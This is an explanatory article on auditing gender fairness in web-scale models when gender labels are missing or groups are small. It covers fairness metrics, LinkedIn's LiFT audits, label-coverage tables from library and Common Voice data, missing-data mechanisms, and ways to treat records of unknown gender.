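# Measuring gender fairness in web-scale models when gender labels are missing and groups are small

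## What a fairness metric needs, and what went wrong in one LinkedIn model

A fairness metric measures how differently a machine learning model treats groups of people. To compute one, an auditor chooses a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as gender, race or age, and calculates the same rate for each group, such as how often the model recommends women to recruiters and how often it recommends men. The difference between the two rates is the fairness gap. This requires knowing which group each person belongs to and having enough people in each group for its rate to be stable. In large web systems, both conditions often fail. Many users never state a gender, and a dataset of millions can hold only a few dozen usable cases for one gender in one country.

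"Web-scale" systems work on millions of records or more. They include ranking models that order search results, recommendation models that suggest jobs or acquaintances, safety models that flag abusive messages, and large language and vision models trained on text and images from the web. Gender labels are scarce in these systems for different reasons. On a professional network, some members leave the gender field blank. A chatbot may have little more than a user's first name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) measured gender fairness over millions of ChatGPT conversations by having OpenAI's models answer the same opening message under different first names. This method does not require the user's gender, but it misses any unfairness tied to how women and men write. Images scraped from the web may have no gender labels. LAION-400M, a public collection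 of 400 million image-text pairs, came without them, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to assign a perceived gender to each of almost 200 million detected people, with "mixed" and "unclear" as separate categories.

### Three gaps and the counts behind them

Suppose a model gives each person a yes or a no. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model marks someone positive, Y = 1 when the person truly is positive (qualified for the job, for example), and A for gender. Three rates describe how the model treats a group g:

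- Selection rate: SR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = g), the share of the group that the model marks positive.
- True positive rate: TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g), the share of the group's truly positive members that the model marks positive.
- False positive rate: FPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = g), the share of the group's truly negative members that the model wrongly marks positive.

With m for men and w for women, the gaps are:

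- Demographic parity gap = SR(m) − SR(w)
- Equal opportunity gap = TPR(m) − TPR(w)
- Equalized odds gap = the larger of |TPR(m) − TPR(w)| and |FPR(m) − FPR(w)|

A model satisfies equalized odds when the gap is zero. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines equalized odds as the requirement that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction be independent of the protected attribute. Expressing that requirement as a single number takes a convention. The formula above uses the larger of the two differences, but some software averages them.

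A small example in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives one group a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, and the other group 0.4 for both. We can apply the first pair of rates to 200 men and the second to 200 women, with half of each group truly positive.

| | Men | Women | Men − women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive people marked positive | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Truly negative people marked positive | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | −0.20 |
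| All people marked positive | 90 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.05 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.05, and the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps are both 0.30. The model picks men and women about equally often, but it passes over 60 of the 100 qualified women and picks 40 unqualified women. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would miss these errors. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it satisfies demographic parity only if the same proportion of men and women are actually positive.

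The metrics also differ in how many people they use. All 200 women enter the selection rate, but only the 100 truly positive ones enter the TPR. The effective group count is the number of labelled cases that enter a group's metric, which is 100 for the TPR here. If only 5% of the women were truly positive, that count would be 10, and changing the model's decision on one of them would move the TPR by ten percentage points.

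LinkedIn has since settled on predictive parity as its criterion for models that allocate scarce opportunities. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) defines this as people with the same score going on to have the same outcomes, whatever their gender. In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) explain why comparing average outcomes isn't enough. In their toy example, an employer hires everyone above one fixed standard of qualification, but the two groups of hires still average 0.75 and 0.78 because the groups differ in how many highly qualified people they contain. They therefore compare only candidates who just met the standard. This stricter definition of fairness can leave fewer people to measure it on. Too few score exactly at the standard for a useful test, so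 they use a band of scores instead. A wider band makes the estimate more precise but the candidates less comparable.

### The attribute join

Production systems usually store gender separately from the model's own data. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi (2020) describe a typical arrangement in *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)*. LiFT is an open-source library that runs on Apache Spark, which spreads a computation over many machines. To audit a model, it reads one table with each member's ID, model score and true outcome, and another with each member's ID and protected attribute. It then joins the tables by matching rows with the same ID. If a metric needs yes-or-no decisions, LiFT converts the scores using a threshold. The machines then count the cases in each group and add up their counts, producing a small table like the one above, whatever the size of the dataset.

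LiFT does no preprocessing, so the join works only if both tables store the ID in the same format. If one table stores a plain number and the other adds a prefix, the rows do not match. Depending on the type of join, the record of a member who stated a gender is then either dropped or kept with the gender blank. This may happen without an error. If only one region's accounts use the odd format, only that region loses its labels.

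Sampling can shrink a group further. LiFT lets the user set an approximate number of rows to sample before computing model metrics. Sampling one million rows from 28 million keeps about one in 28, so a country with 700 labelled women would contribute about 25.

Privacy is the main reason for the separate table. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe a set-up in which the owner of a model can have its fairness evaluated without ever seeing the demographic data. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system for race and ethnicity that goes further. One team holds the demographic data and another holds the model's results. Each team encrypts the member IDs in both tables with its own key, and because the order of encryption makes no difference, a member ends up with the same twice-encrypted ID in both. The demographic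 data team matches the rows and adds up results that it cannot read, and the model team decrypts only the totals. This design protects privacy well, but nobody can inspect the joined rows and notice that a country has hardly any labels, so the system has to report the group counts along with the gaps.

### The country with hardly any labelled men or women

Vasudevan and Kenthapadi reported on three deployments of LiFT at LinkedIn, with 28 million, 3.5 million and 23 million records. They coded gender as male, female or unknown and combined it with country, so the women in a country formed one group and its members of unknown gender formed another.

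The first model seemed fair except in one country, where there was a gap involving members whose gender was "unknown". This gap may be a result of small samples rather than different treatment of people who withhold their gender, because very few members in that country had a gender recorded as male or female. The paper gives no counts for the country, so readers cannot work out how uncertain the gap was.

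It is easy to misread which side of such a comparison is weak. The word "unknown" draws attention to the people without a label, but they were presumably the large group, with a fairly steady rate. The rates for men and women rested on a handful of people, and a few unusual cases among them could open a gap against any group at all. (What a result for the unknown bucket means even when every group is large is a separate question, since the bucket mixes women, men and others.)

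An auditor should check how many people in each group have a label before interpreting the gap between groups. If the groups are small, the auditor should also run a statistical test on the gap before anyone changes the model because of it. LiFT includes a permutation test for this.

LinkedIn's later publications handle unlabelled members in different ways. Yu and Saint-Jacques kept "unknown" as a third group when they audited older versions of two recommendation models, one that notifies members of new jobs and one that suggests connections. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues studied a feature that recommends profiles and reported that 54.7% of the recommended members were men and 45.3% were women, after excluding members who were non-binary, had declined to answer or were of unknown gender. These percentages don't show what share of members had gender labels, and they acknowledge that LinkedIn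 may lack demographic data for many members.

### Statistical bias and sampling variance

Missing labels and small groups produce different kinds of error. Let D be the gap that an auditor computes, and d the gap she would find if she knew everyone's gender and had an unlimited number of people. Over repeated samples of the same size, with E for the average, the squared error splits into two parts:

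E[(D − d)²] = (E[D] − d)² + Var(D)

The statistical bias, E[D] − d, is a systematic error that stays the same even if the auditor collects more data of the same kind. The sampling variance, Var(D), is how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next, and it shrinks as the groups grow.

Missing labels cause statistical bias when the model performs differently on labelled and unlabelled people. Suppose 400 of 1,000 truly positive women have stated their gender. The model finds 360 of those 400, or 90%, but only 420 of the other 600, or 70%. The TPR for all 1,000 women is therefore 0.78. If men's TPR is 0.80 with or without a label, the true gap, men minus women, is 0.02. A complete-case estimate, which uses only the records with a known gender, gives 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The auditor would report that the model favours women by ten percentage points, when it actually favours men by two.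 With ten times as many members and the same disclosure habits, the estimate would still be −0.10 on average. If the model found labelled and unlabelled women at the same rate, the missing labels would cause no statistical bias here.

Sampling variance is a problem even when everyone's gender is known. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) drew random test sets of 50, 100 or 200 cases from four datasets common in fairness research, 1,000 times for each size. Many of the resulting TPR gaps were two or three times the true one, and a fair share had the wrong sign, so the disadvantaged group appeared to be favoured. The paper also simulated a population in which the smaller group makes up 20%, a fifth of each group is truly positive, and the true TPRs are 95% and 90%. An auditor would need at least 96,000 cases with known outcomes to have a 95% chance of estimating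 that gap to within one percentage point. The number is this large because only the truly positive members of the smaller group count toward its TPR, and they make up just 3,840 of the 96,000.

Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a study of fairness in vision-language assistants, reports large variance in its subgroup gaps on a set of chest X-rays. It attributes this partly to the small subgroups and partly to measuring the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, since extreme values are inherently unstable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites earlier evidence that even a large dataset can give extremely noisy estimates for minority subgroups, and notes that crossing several attributes makes the problem worse. LinkedIn's split crossed two attributes, gender and country.

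Missing labels also increase sampling variance, because people without a label drop out of the groups. In the example above, the effective group count for women fell from 1,000 to 400. The typical random error of a rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the error for women grew by a factor of about 1.6. Collecting two and a half times as many records would reverse that increase but would not change the statistical bias.

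Osoba and colleagues faced both problems with race and ethnicity. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members had reported theirs in a voluntary survey, which was too few for general use, and these respondents had selected themselves. The team tried to correct for the self-selection with propensity scores, a method that in its usual form gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people missing from the survey. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but the team could not get their size right. It dropped the method because it needed the size to decide what to fix, and because it would have had to recalibrate the method for every model it tested.

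## Counting the gender labels and finding where they are missing

An audit starts with a count. Gender coverage is the share of records for which a gender label is known:

gender coverage = records with a usable gender label ÷ all records

The remaining records form the unknown bucket. An auditor can compute gender coverage in one pass over the joined table, before looking at any fairness gap. A single figure for the whole dataset is a weak check, though, because a country with few records hardly changes it, even if none of those records have labels.

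Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. In *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, 39% of the roughly 2.5 million English clips have no gender label. The same release has 3,961 clips in Ushojo, a language of northern Pakistan, and lists the gender as undefined for all of them. The unlabelled share for the two languages combined is still 39%, which hides the complete lack of gender labels in Ushojo.

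The auditor therefore repeats the count within slices of the data, such as each country or language. Slicing by true outcome is also useful, because gender coverage among truly positive people may differ from coverage in general. Slicing by the model's score or decision can reveal statistical bias. In the earlier example, the model found 360 of the 400 truly positive women with a gender label and 420 of the 600 without one. Suppose there are also 1,000 truly positive men, 400 of them labelled, and the model finds 80% of the men in both the labelled and unlabelled groups.

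| Truly positive people | Labelled | All | Gender coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 680 | 1,580 | 43% |
| Missed by the model | 120 | 420 | 29% |

The auditor can fill in this table without knowing the gender of anyone in the unknown bucket. The drop from 43% to 29% suggests that the model works better for labelled people, which made the complete-case estimate wrong. Equal figures would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a difference among women can cancel an opposite one among men. If the true outcomes are not yet known, the auditor can compare bands of the model's score instead.

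Slicing the counts by time reveals problems that a yearly average would obscure, such as a new sign-up form that omits the gender question or a database migration that breaks the join.

### A coverage table for book authors

Ekstrand and Kluver (2021), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, measured how often recommendation algorithms suggest books by women and by men. Ratings datasets do not normally include the author's gender, so they looked it up through a chain of public library data. They used a book's ISBN to find its record at Open Library or the Library of Congress, and took the first author's name from that record. They then searched for the name in the Virtual International Authority File (VIAF), a directory of authors that libraries around the world contribute to, and read off the gender. A book could drop out at any step, and they counted the losses at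 each step separately. Ekstrand and Kluver's 2019 preprint gives these percentages of books:

| Result of the lookup | Amazon | GoodReads | Library of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No book record | 46.2% | – | – |
| Book record without an author | 7.1% | 53.3% | 15.6% |
| Author without an authority record | 6.7% | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Authority record, gender unknown | 10.5% | 8.0% | 24.7% |
| Ambiguous (authority records disagree) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
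| Male | 20.0% | 21.9% | 40.8% |
| Female | 8.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| **Gender coverage (male + female)** | **28.8%** | **35.1%** | **52.8%** |

Amazon's gender coverage was only 28.8%, mainly because 60% of its books dropped out before the lookup reached a gender field. Of the 40% that did reach an authority record, 72% had a usable gender, compared with 67% for the Library of Congress's own books. An auditor could therefore raise coverage more by finding missing book records than by filling in unknown genders. If every Amazon book had a book record, and the newly matched books behaved like the others, coverage would rise to about 54%. Filling in every unknown gender in the authority records would raise it only to 39%.

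GoodReads has no author for 53.3% of its books, and Amazon's first two rows also add up to 53.3%. The GoodReads data comes with its own book records, which Ekstrand and Kluver used only as identifiers, so no GoodReads book could fail the first step. The same kind of book probably drops out of both datasets but is counted in different rows. Anyone comparing two coverage tables has to check that the rows mean the same thing in both.

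Women wrote 30.6% of the Amazon books whose author's gender is known and 22.7% of such books at the Library of Congress. Ekstrand and Kluver say they do not know whether the books without a link or a known author gender are more often by one gender, so these figures describe only the labelled books.

Gender labels can also be wrong where they are present. The library format behind VIAF allows any term for gender, as well as start and end dates for an identity, but VIAF held only "male", "female" and "unknown". A non-binary author was therefore either listed as unknown or given a wrong label, and wrong labels still count toward gender coverage.

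Repeating the audit today would be harder because gender labels have been removed as a matter of policy. The PCC Task Group on Gender (2025), part of a cooperative of cataloguing libraries, reports that the Library of Congress and the library organisation OCLC have removed the gender field from all existing name authority records in their shared file. The system now rejects new records that contain it. The group's guidance on biographical notes treats gender as personally identifying information.

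### Each reason for a missing label needs its own repair

Few production tables record why a gender label is missing. A blank field may mean that nobody asked the person, that the person declined to answer, that a join failed, that a lookup by name gave conflicting results, or that the form had no option for the person's gender. If the system stores all five as the same blank, the auditor cannot tell which repair would help. Storing a reason code next to the blank solves this for new records.

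Missing labels are easiest to fix when the cause is a failed join, because the labels already exist. The auditor counts the IDs in the model's table that have no match in the attribute table separately from those that match a row with an empty gender field. If many IDs have no match, an engineer needs to correct the key, which doesn't require collecting new personal data.

Better engineering cannot help when nobody asked people for their gender. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe why companies often don't ask. Most legal and policy teams advise against collecting sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it, and a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it may become liable. Research datasets have the same gap. *MOS-Bias* (2026), a study of whether listeners' ratings of speech quality reflect men's and women's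 perceptions equally, needed the gender of both speakers and listeners, but only one of the datasets its toolkit supported recorded both.

Missing labels can be filled in by starting to ask people their gender or by getting the labels another way. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, self-reporting probably gives the most accurate labels but can give the sparsest. Having other people assign the labels gives more complete but much less accurate data, and it costs too much for large datasets. Statistical inference also trades accuracy for completeness but is cheap enough to use at scale.

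An auditor who infers gender from the names of people who declined to state it overrides their choice. A clearer explanation may persuade some of them to answer, since Andrus and Villeneuve note that many people share sensitive attributes only if they have an incentive or support the purpose. The analysis has to allow for missing labels for the rest. Recording explicit refusals separately from unanswered questions helps. Common Voice does this with a "prefer not to say" option, although its "unspecified" category may still mix people who skipped the question with people who never noticed it.

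Ekstrand and Kluver matched authors by name, so two authors with the same name and different genders could produce conflicting gender labels. A second identifier, such as a date of birth, could separate them. Guessing the more common gender for the name would label more authors but add errors.

When the schema has no category for someone's gender, the organisation usually cannot recode the old data, because the person either left the field blank or picked an option that did not fit. It has to change the form and ask again. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited eight speech datasets and found that three had only male and female labels. Common Voice also offers "non-binary" and "transgender", but a speaker can select only one, so a transgender man has to choose between "transgender" and "male". Three of the eight datasets used free text, which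 avoids this problem but leaves the auditor to group the answers afterwards.

### Clips and speakers

The share of records with a gender label also depends on whether the records are clips or speakers. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) reports both shares, and they differ widely in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan.

| Common Voice 25.0 | Pashto | English |
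|---|---|---|
| Clips | 4,850,876 | 2,574,404 |
| Clips with gender declared | 63.3% | 61.1% |
| Speakers | 8,239 | 99,724 |
| Speakers with gender declared | 1.7% | 21.9% |

Pashto looks slightly better labelled than English when clips are counted, but almost none of its speakers have a gender label. The clip count is high because 275 speakers labelled female recorded about three million Pashto clips, or some 11,000 each. The 25,078 clips labelled male come from only 36 speakers. An auditor comparing a speech recogniser's errors on men and women would therefore have plenty of male recordings but only 36 male voices, and hundreds of clips of one man are weak evidence of how well the recogniser works for others.

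These percentages depend on how the labels are counted. The "declared" clips include 2,687 whose speakers chose "prefer not to say", and without them the share with a usable gender is 63.2%. The difference is small here, but it would be larger on a platform where many people choose that option. The Pashto data also lists 311 speakers as male or female, while the summary lists only 138 with a declared gender. The summary seems to leave out anyone with an unspecified clip, which would exclude speakers who stated their gender partway through.

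Comparing a share of speakers with a share of clips can produce a false trend in missing gender labels. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and ur Rehman, 2026) reports that 98% of speakers in the September 2025 release gave no gender, and concludes that the data cannot support an audit by gender. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that 42% of clips in the December 2025 release had no gender label. Because the first figure counts speakers and the second counts clips, the difference doesn't show that the share of missing labels more than halved in three months. In the March 2026 release, 98% of speakers still had clips with no gender specified.

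Jahani and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the missing labels. In the December release, 57.76% of clips had a female label and only 0.26% had a male one. The researchers listened to 300 random unlabelled clips and thought that many of the voices sounded male. They present this as an illustration, not a way to assign gender, and a voice is weak evidence of gender. Still, it suggests that men were much less likely than women to have a label. If only one in ten of the million unlabelled clips came from a man, there would be about 16 times as many unlabelled male clips as labelled ones.

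### From 200,000 records to 12

Low gender coverage combines with other conditions to shrink a group. For a TPR, the effective group count is:

count for group g = N × c × s × p

N is the number of records, c is gender coverage, s is the group's share of the labelled records, and p is the share of the group's labelled members who are truly positive. For example, a country might have 200,000 records, where 2% have a gender label, 30% of the labelled people are women, and 1% of each gender is truly positive.

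| Step | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 200,000 (both) | |
| With a gender label (2%) | 4,000 (both) | |
| Split by gender (30% and 70%) | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Truly positive (1%) | 12 | 28 |

The effective group counts for the TPR are 12 women and 28 men. One changed decision moves the women's TPR by 8.3 percentage points, and the confidence interval around any gap will be very wide. The country in LinkedIn's audit may have had similar counts.

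Other metrics for the same country are more reliable because their samples are larger. The selection rate is based on 1,200 women and 2,800 men, and the false positive rate on 1,188 women and 2,772 men. A dashboard that shows one sample size per country hides this difference, so each metric needs its own counts.

By the same formula, the auditor would need about 33,300 labelled records to have 100 truly positive women, which means raising gender coverage from 2% to nearly 17%. If coverage stayed at 2%, she would need about 1.7 million records from that country. Neither is likely to happen soon, and the problem would not show in the global figure. If the country belonged to a system with 20 million records and 70% gender coverage everywhere else, overall coverage would be 69.3%.

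### A fully labelled dataset can still lack a group

Gender coverage measures how many records have a gender label, while representation measures how many records, if any, come from each group. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) compares speech recognition for male and female speakers on a test set in which every utterance has a gender label. With one mix of training data, the word error rate for speakers without a cleft was 10.00% for women and 4.09% for men. The paper points out that the women's figure comes from 8 utterances and the men's from 58. Better labelling could not have increased the number of women's utterances, because there were no more recordings of women to label.

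The literature often calls representation "coverage". Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, say that a dataset covers a group if it contains at least a fixed number of its members, such as 50. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) divides the number of subgroups found in a dataset by the number that ought to be there. The country above has 1,200 labelled women, so it would pass both tests for women, but only 12 of them can be used to calculate the TPR.

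In *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out that a group may be poorly represented because the sampling method reaches only part of the population, and that even perfect random sampling leaves a small group small. Sheppard and colleagues found that people with a gender outside the male and female categories made up between 0 and 1.4% of speakers in the six datasets built for speech technology. A larger dataset did not ensure better representation. They found one speaker labelled non-binary or transgender among the 122 in a collection of Edinburgh accents, but none in Common Voice 22.0, which had 778 times as many speakers. By version 25.0, English Common Voice listed 17 non-binary and 11 transgender speakers among almost 100,000.

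Dataset builders sometimes remove a small group themselves. Fair-speech, a dataset made for testing fairness, excludes non-binary speakers because there were too few recordings and its creators did not want to show skewed results. This avoids publishing an unreliable number, but it prevents anyone from combining those recordings with others later. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that smaller projects run with the community may reach people whom open calls do not. One such collection recruited its 14 speakers through word of mouth and social media, and the recordings are available only after a meeting with the lead researcher.

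When gender coverage is low, an auditor cannot tell whether a group is absent or just unlabelled. Pashto Common Voice has no clips labelled non-binary or transgender, but about 8,000 speakers are unlabelled, so people from these groups may still have recorded some. Mousavi and colleagues explain why it takes so much work to establish that a group is absent. People can confirm that an unlabelled image collection contains at least 50 women by finding 50, but to confirm that it contains fewer, they may have to check almost every image. In their method, workers look at a batch of images and report whether any woman appears in it. A "no" rules out the whole batch, and after a "yes" the algorithm can split the batch in half and repeat the question.

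## What to do with records whose gender is unknown

After an auditor has counted the gender labels and repaired what she can, some records still have none. She can drop them, treat "unknown" as a group of its own, give more weight to the labelled records that resemble them, or calculate the range of fairness gaps that the missing labels leave possible. (Inferring gender from names or other clues is a further option, with errors of its own.)

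Most analysts drop incomplete records, sometimes without deciding to. The standard regression functions in the statistics language R leave out any row with a missing value unless the user changes a setting. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, reviewed 158 observational studies from two leading political science journals. Half stated or implied dropping incomplete records, and only 7% described a statistical model for filling in missing values. Fairness auditors have had less guidance on this choice than they might expect. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), earlier surveys of the field mostly cover methods that assume everyone's demographic data is known.

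### When dropping the records is harmless

Let c be the gender coverage within one group, such as the share of women whose gender label is known. The group's true rate is then a weighted average:

true rate = c × L + (1 − c) × U

L is the rate among the group's labelled members and U is the rate among its unlabelled members. A complete-case estimate uses L alone, so its error is:

L − true rate = (1 − c) × (L − U)

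If some labels are missing, dropping those records gives the right selection rate for a gender only when L equals U, meaning that the model selects labelled and unlabelled people of that gender equally often. The error in the gap is the men's error minus the women's, so equal errors would cancel. The auditor cannot rely on this because she doesn't know U for either gender.

For the TPR, every term refers only to truly positive people. In the earlier example, the error in the women's TPR was 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.12. The men's TPR had no error, so the gap was also off by 0.12.

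Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal TPRs. Suppose half of the labelled women and half of the unlabelled women are truly positive. The model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 among labelled women, and a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 among unlabelled women. It selects half of the women in each group, so dropping the unlabelled women leaves the selection rate unchanged but overstates the TPR.

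Medical statisticians have derived similar conditions. *To adjust or not to adjust?* (2021) shows that dropping trial patients with incomplete records generally gives the wrong treatment effect, even in a very large trial, unless the average effect is the same for patients with complete and incomplete records. It recommends against the practice, partly because the patients with missing data are often severely ill. Whether dropping records is valid also depends on the population being studied. *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population* (2024) found that values missing only outside the population of interest did no harm unless the missingness was related to the outcome. Likewise, a complete-case gap is valid for members who stated their gender but misleading when an auditor presents it as a result for all members.

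### Three missingness mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a missing value depends on. For gender labels, the three classes are:

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): everyone has the same chance of lacking a label. For example, a faulty database migration erases the gender of a random tenth of accounts.
- Missing at random (MAR): the chance depends on recorded information but not on gender once that information is taken into account. For example, new accounts often lack a label because the sign-up form no longer asks for it, but new women lack one as often as new men.
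- Missing not at random (MNAR): the chance depends on gender itself, or on something else unrecorded, even among people whose records are otherwise alike. For example, women leave the field blank more often than men because they fear harassment.

Fear of harassment is a realistic reason for leaving gender unstated. In *Exploring the gender gap in the Spanish Wikipedia*, Minguillón, Meneses and colleagues (2021) suggest that some women may hide their gender behind a neutral profile. They cite earlier research in which Wikipedia editors, especially women, named harassment and intimidation as their main concerns.

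Dropping records with unknown gender is safe under MCAR, apart from the smaller sample, but under MAR or MNAR it may or may not bias the measured gap between genders. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women state their gender, and the choice has nothing to do with how the model treats them. The labels are MNAR, but the labelled women are a random sample of women and the labelled men are a random sample of men, so the complete-case gap is unbiased. The share of women among labelled members is still too low. Under MAR, the gap can be biased. If new accounts often lack a label and the model rarely selects them, the selection rates among labelled members are too high for both genders, and the gap is wrong if new accounts are more common among women than men.

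Lin and Liu show the same thing by simulating a treatment effect whose true value is 1. They removed a quarter of one variable's values in three different ways, all of them MNAR. In one version, analyzing only the complete records gave the right effect. In another it did not, but reweighting those records by their chance of treatment corrected the estimate. In the third, neither approach worked. The results differed because of what else influenced the missingness, which the term MNAR does not specify.

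An auditor cannot tell MAR from MNAR using the data alone, because the test would require the missing genders. She can rule out MCAR if, as in the earlier table, people the model missed have lower gender coverage than people it found. To distinguish the other two, she has to learn how the labels were lost, for example from the history of the sign-up form.

Voluntary donation of data in hiring is a case where MNAR is likely. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, designed a system in which job applicants can give their gender or ethnicity to a trusted third party, which then computes fairness metrics jointly with the employer over encrypted data. They call MCAR nearly impossible in this setting and MNAR highly possible, since members of a minority may be less willing to share. To reduce pressure on applicants, the design asks for consent only after they have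 their results. But the result may affect who agrees, and He and colleagues leave that question open. A hypothetical employer that hires 10% of both women and men shows what could happen:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hired | 100 | 100 |
| Hired and donated their gender | 50 | 50 |
| Rejected and donated their gender | 180 | 360 |
| Hiring rate among donors | 21.7% | 12.2% |

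Rejected women donate half as often as rejected men, so the complete-case estimate shows a 9.5-percentage-point gap in favour of women when the true gap is zero. The employer could not detect this pattern in its own records because the system hides who donated. Detecting it would require the joint computation to count donors among hired and rejected applicants and release the totals. A test of the software covered 1.78 million applications to a large European job platform. It provides no evidence about who would donate, because it simulated the third party and used genders and ages that candidates had already volunteered on the platform.

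### Dropped records in published studies

Some studies drop records at several steps. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback* (2021) discarded Amazon books whose author it could not identify, then those for which a name service could not assign the author a gender with at least 90% confidence. The remaining books were almost evenly split, with 58,369 by men and 58,220 by women. Ekstrand and Kluver used library records and found a women's share of only 30.6%. The two studies used different releases of the Amazon data, and other filtering may have contributed, so missing labels may explain only part of the difference.

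In their analysis of recommendations, Ekstrand and Kluver also dropped people, because they sampled only users who had rated at least five books with a known author gender. This minimum is sensible for estimating a reader's preferences, but it excludes people who mostly read books that the library records do not cover.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to test whether hiding race and sex labels from several methods for making a model fairer changed which method an audit recommended. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8%, when Tomar reran the audit with all the labels but a different random seed and sample. However, Tomar kept every label for computing the fairness metrics, so the experiment does not test complete-case estimates.

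### "Unknown" as a group

Keeping the unlabelled records as a third group avoids throwing them away, and LinkedIn's auditors did this in several of the audits described earlier. The difficulty is interpreting the result. If π is the share of women in the unknown bucket, and everyone else in it is a man, the bucket's rate is:

rate of the unknown bucket = π × U(w) + (1 − π) × U(m)

Here U(w) and U(m) are the rates of unlabelled women and men. Including people of other genders adds further terms. The auditor observes only the total, which many combinations of π, U(w) and U(m) could produce.

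A gap between men and the unknown bucket can appear even when the model treats women and men identically. Suppose it selects 60% of labelled men, 60% of labelled women and 42% of the unknown bucket. If 30% of the bucket consists of fake accounts that the model never selects, it selects 60% of the real people there too. New accounts can have a similar effect, because they often have an empty gender field and little activity for a model to rank. A failed join that removes one country's labels can also create a gap, if the model selects fewer people in that country for reasons unrelated to gender.

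Comparing the unknown bucket with labelled women and labelled men can also hide a real gap. Suppose the model selects 60% of both labelled groups. If half of the unknown bucket are women, whom the model selects at 50%, and half are men, whom it selects at 70%, the bucket's rate is also 60%. All three groups then have the same rate, although unlabelled women are 20 percentage points behind unlabelled men.

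To interpret a gap against the unknown bucket, the auditor can remove known fake accounts and compare labelled and unlabelled people within the same country and account age. If the gap remains, the model may be penalising people who leave profile fields blank. This result would be worth investigating, but it cannot show a gap between women and men. Comparing the unknown buckets of two platforms is even less informative. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) cites a study of sign-up forms in which Facebook required a gender and LinkedIn did not, so people with a blank field on one site may have little in common with those on the other.

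Keeping unknown records as a third group also affects percentages. Minguillón and colleagues classified active editors of the Spanish Wikipedia as women, men or unknown, and reported that women made up 11.6% of all the editors they analysed. Because that total includes the unknown editors, the true share is higher if any of them are women. Wikipedia's interface, by contrast, calls an editor who has not stated a gender *usuario*, the masculine form of "user", so readers may count undeclared women as men.

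"Unknown" is easier to justify as a category of a background variable than as one of the groups under comparison. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, ran an audit both with an "unknown" category and on complete cases. Anterior's system recommends whether a US health insurer should approve a treatment in advance or pass the request to a human reviewer. They compared how often it disagreed with nurses' decisions across demographic groups in 7,166 cases, adjusting for the medical guideline and one other characteristic. Race was missing from 86.9% of cases, so when they adjusted for race they had to choose between keeping "unknown" as a category and losing most of the data. The differences in error rate, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

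| Comparison, adjusted for guideline and race | "Unknown" race kept | Complete cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.52 (−0.74 to 1.69) | 0.23 (−3.30 to 3.94) |
| Age | 0.30 (−0.93 to 1.57) | 1.18 (−3.02 to 5.47) |
| Socioeconomic status | −0.30 (−2.60 to 2.31) | 0.35 (−8.40 to 12.65) |

They had decided beforehand to tolerate a difference of up to five points. The sex comparison stays within that limit with either method. On complete cases, however, its interval is three times as wide, and the other two comparisons become inconclusive. (The paper's text states that the sex comparison became more precise, but its tables contradict this.) Keeping the "unknown" category preserves precision but hardly adjusts for race, because nearly nine in ten cases fall in that category.

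Both versions also dropped the 661 cases (9.2%) in which the patient's sex was missing, so their agreement on sex provides no evidence about whether including those cases would have changed the result.

### Weighting the labelled records

If labels are missing at random (MAR), the auditor can correct the complete-case estimate with inverse-probability weighting. She uses information recorded for everyone to estimate each labelled person's chance of having a label, then weights that person by 1 divided by that chance. Someone with a 20% chance counts five times, representing themselves and four similar people without labels.

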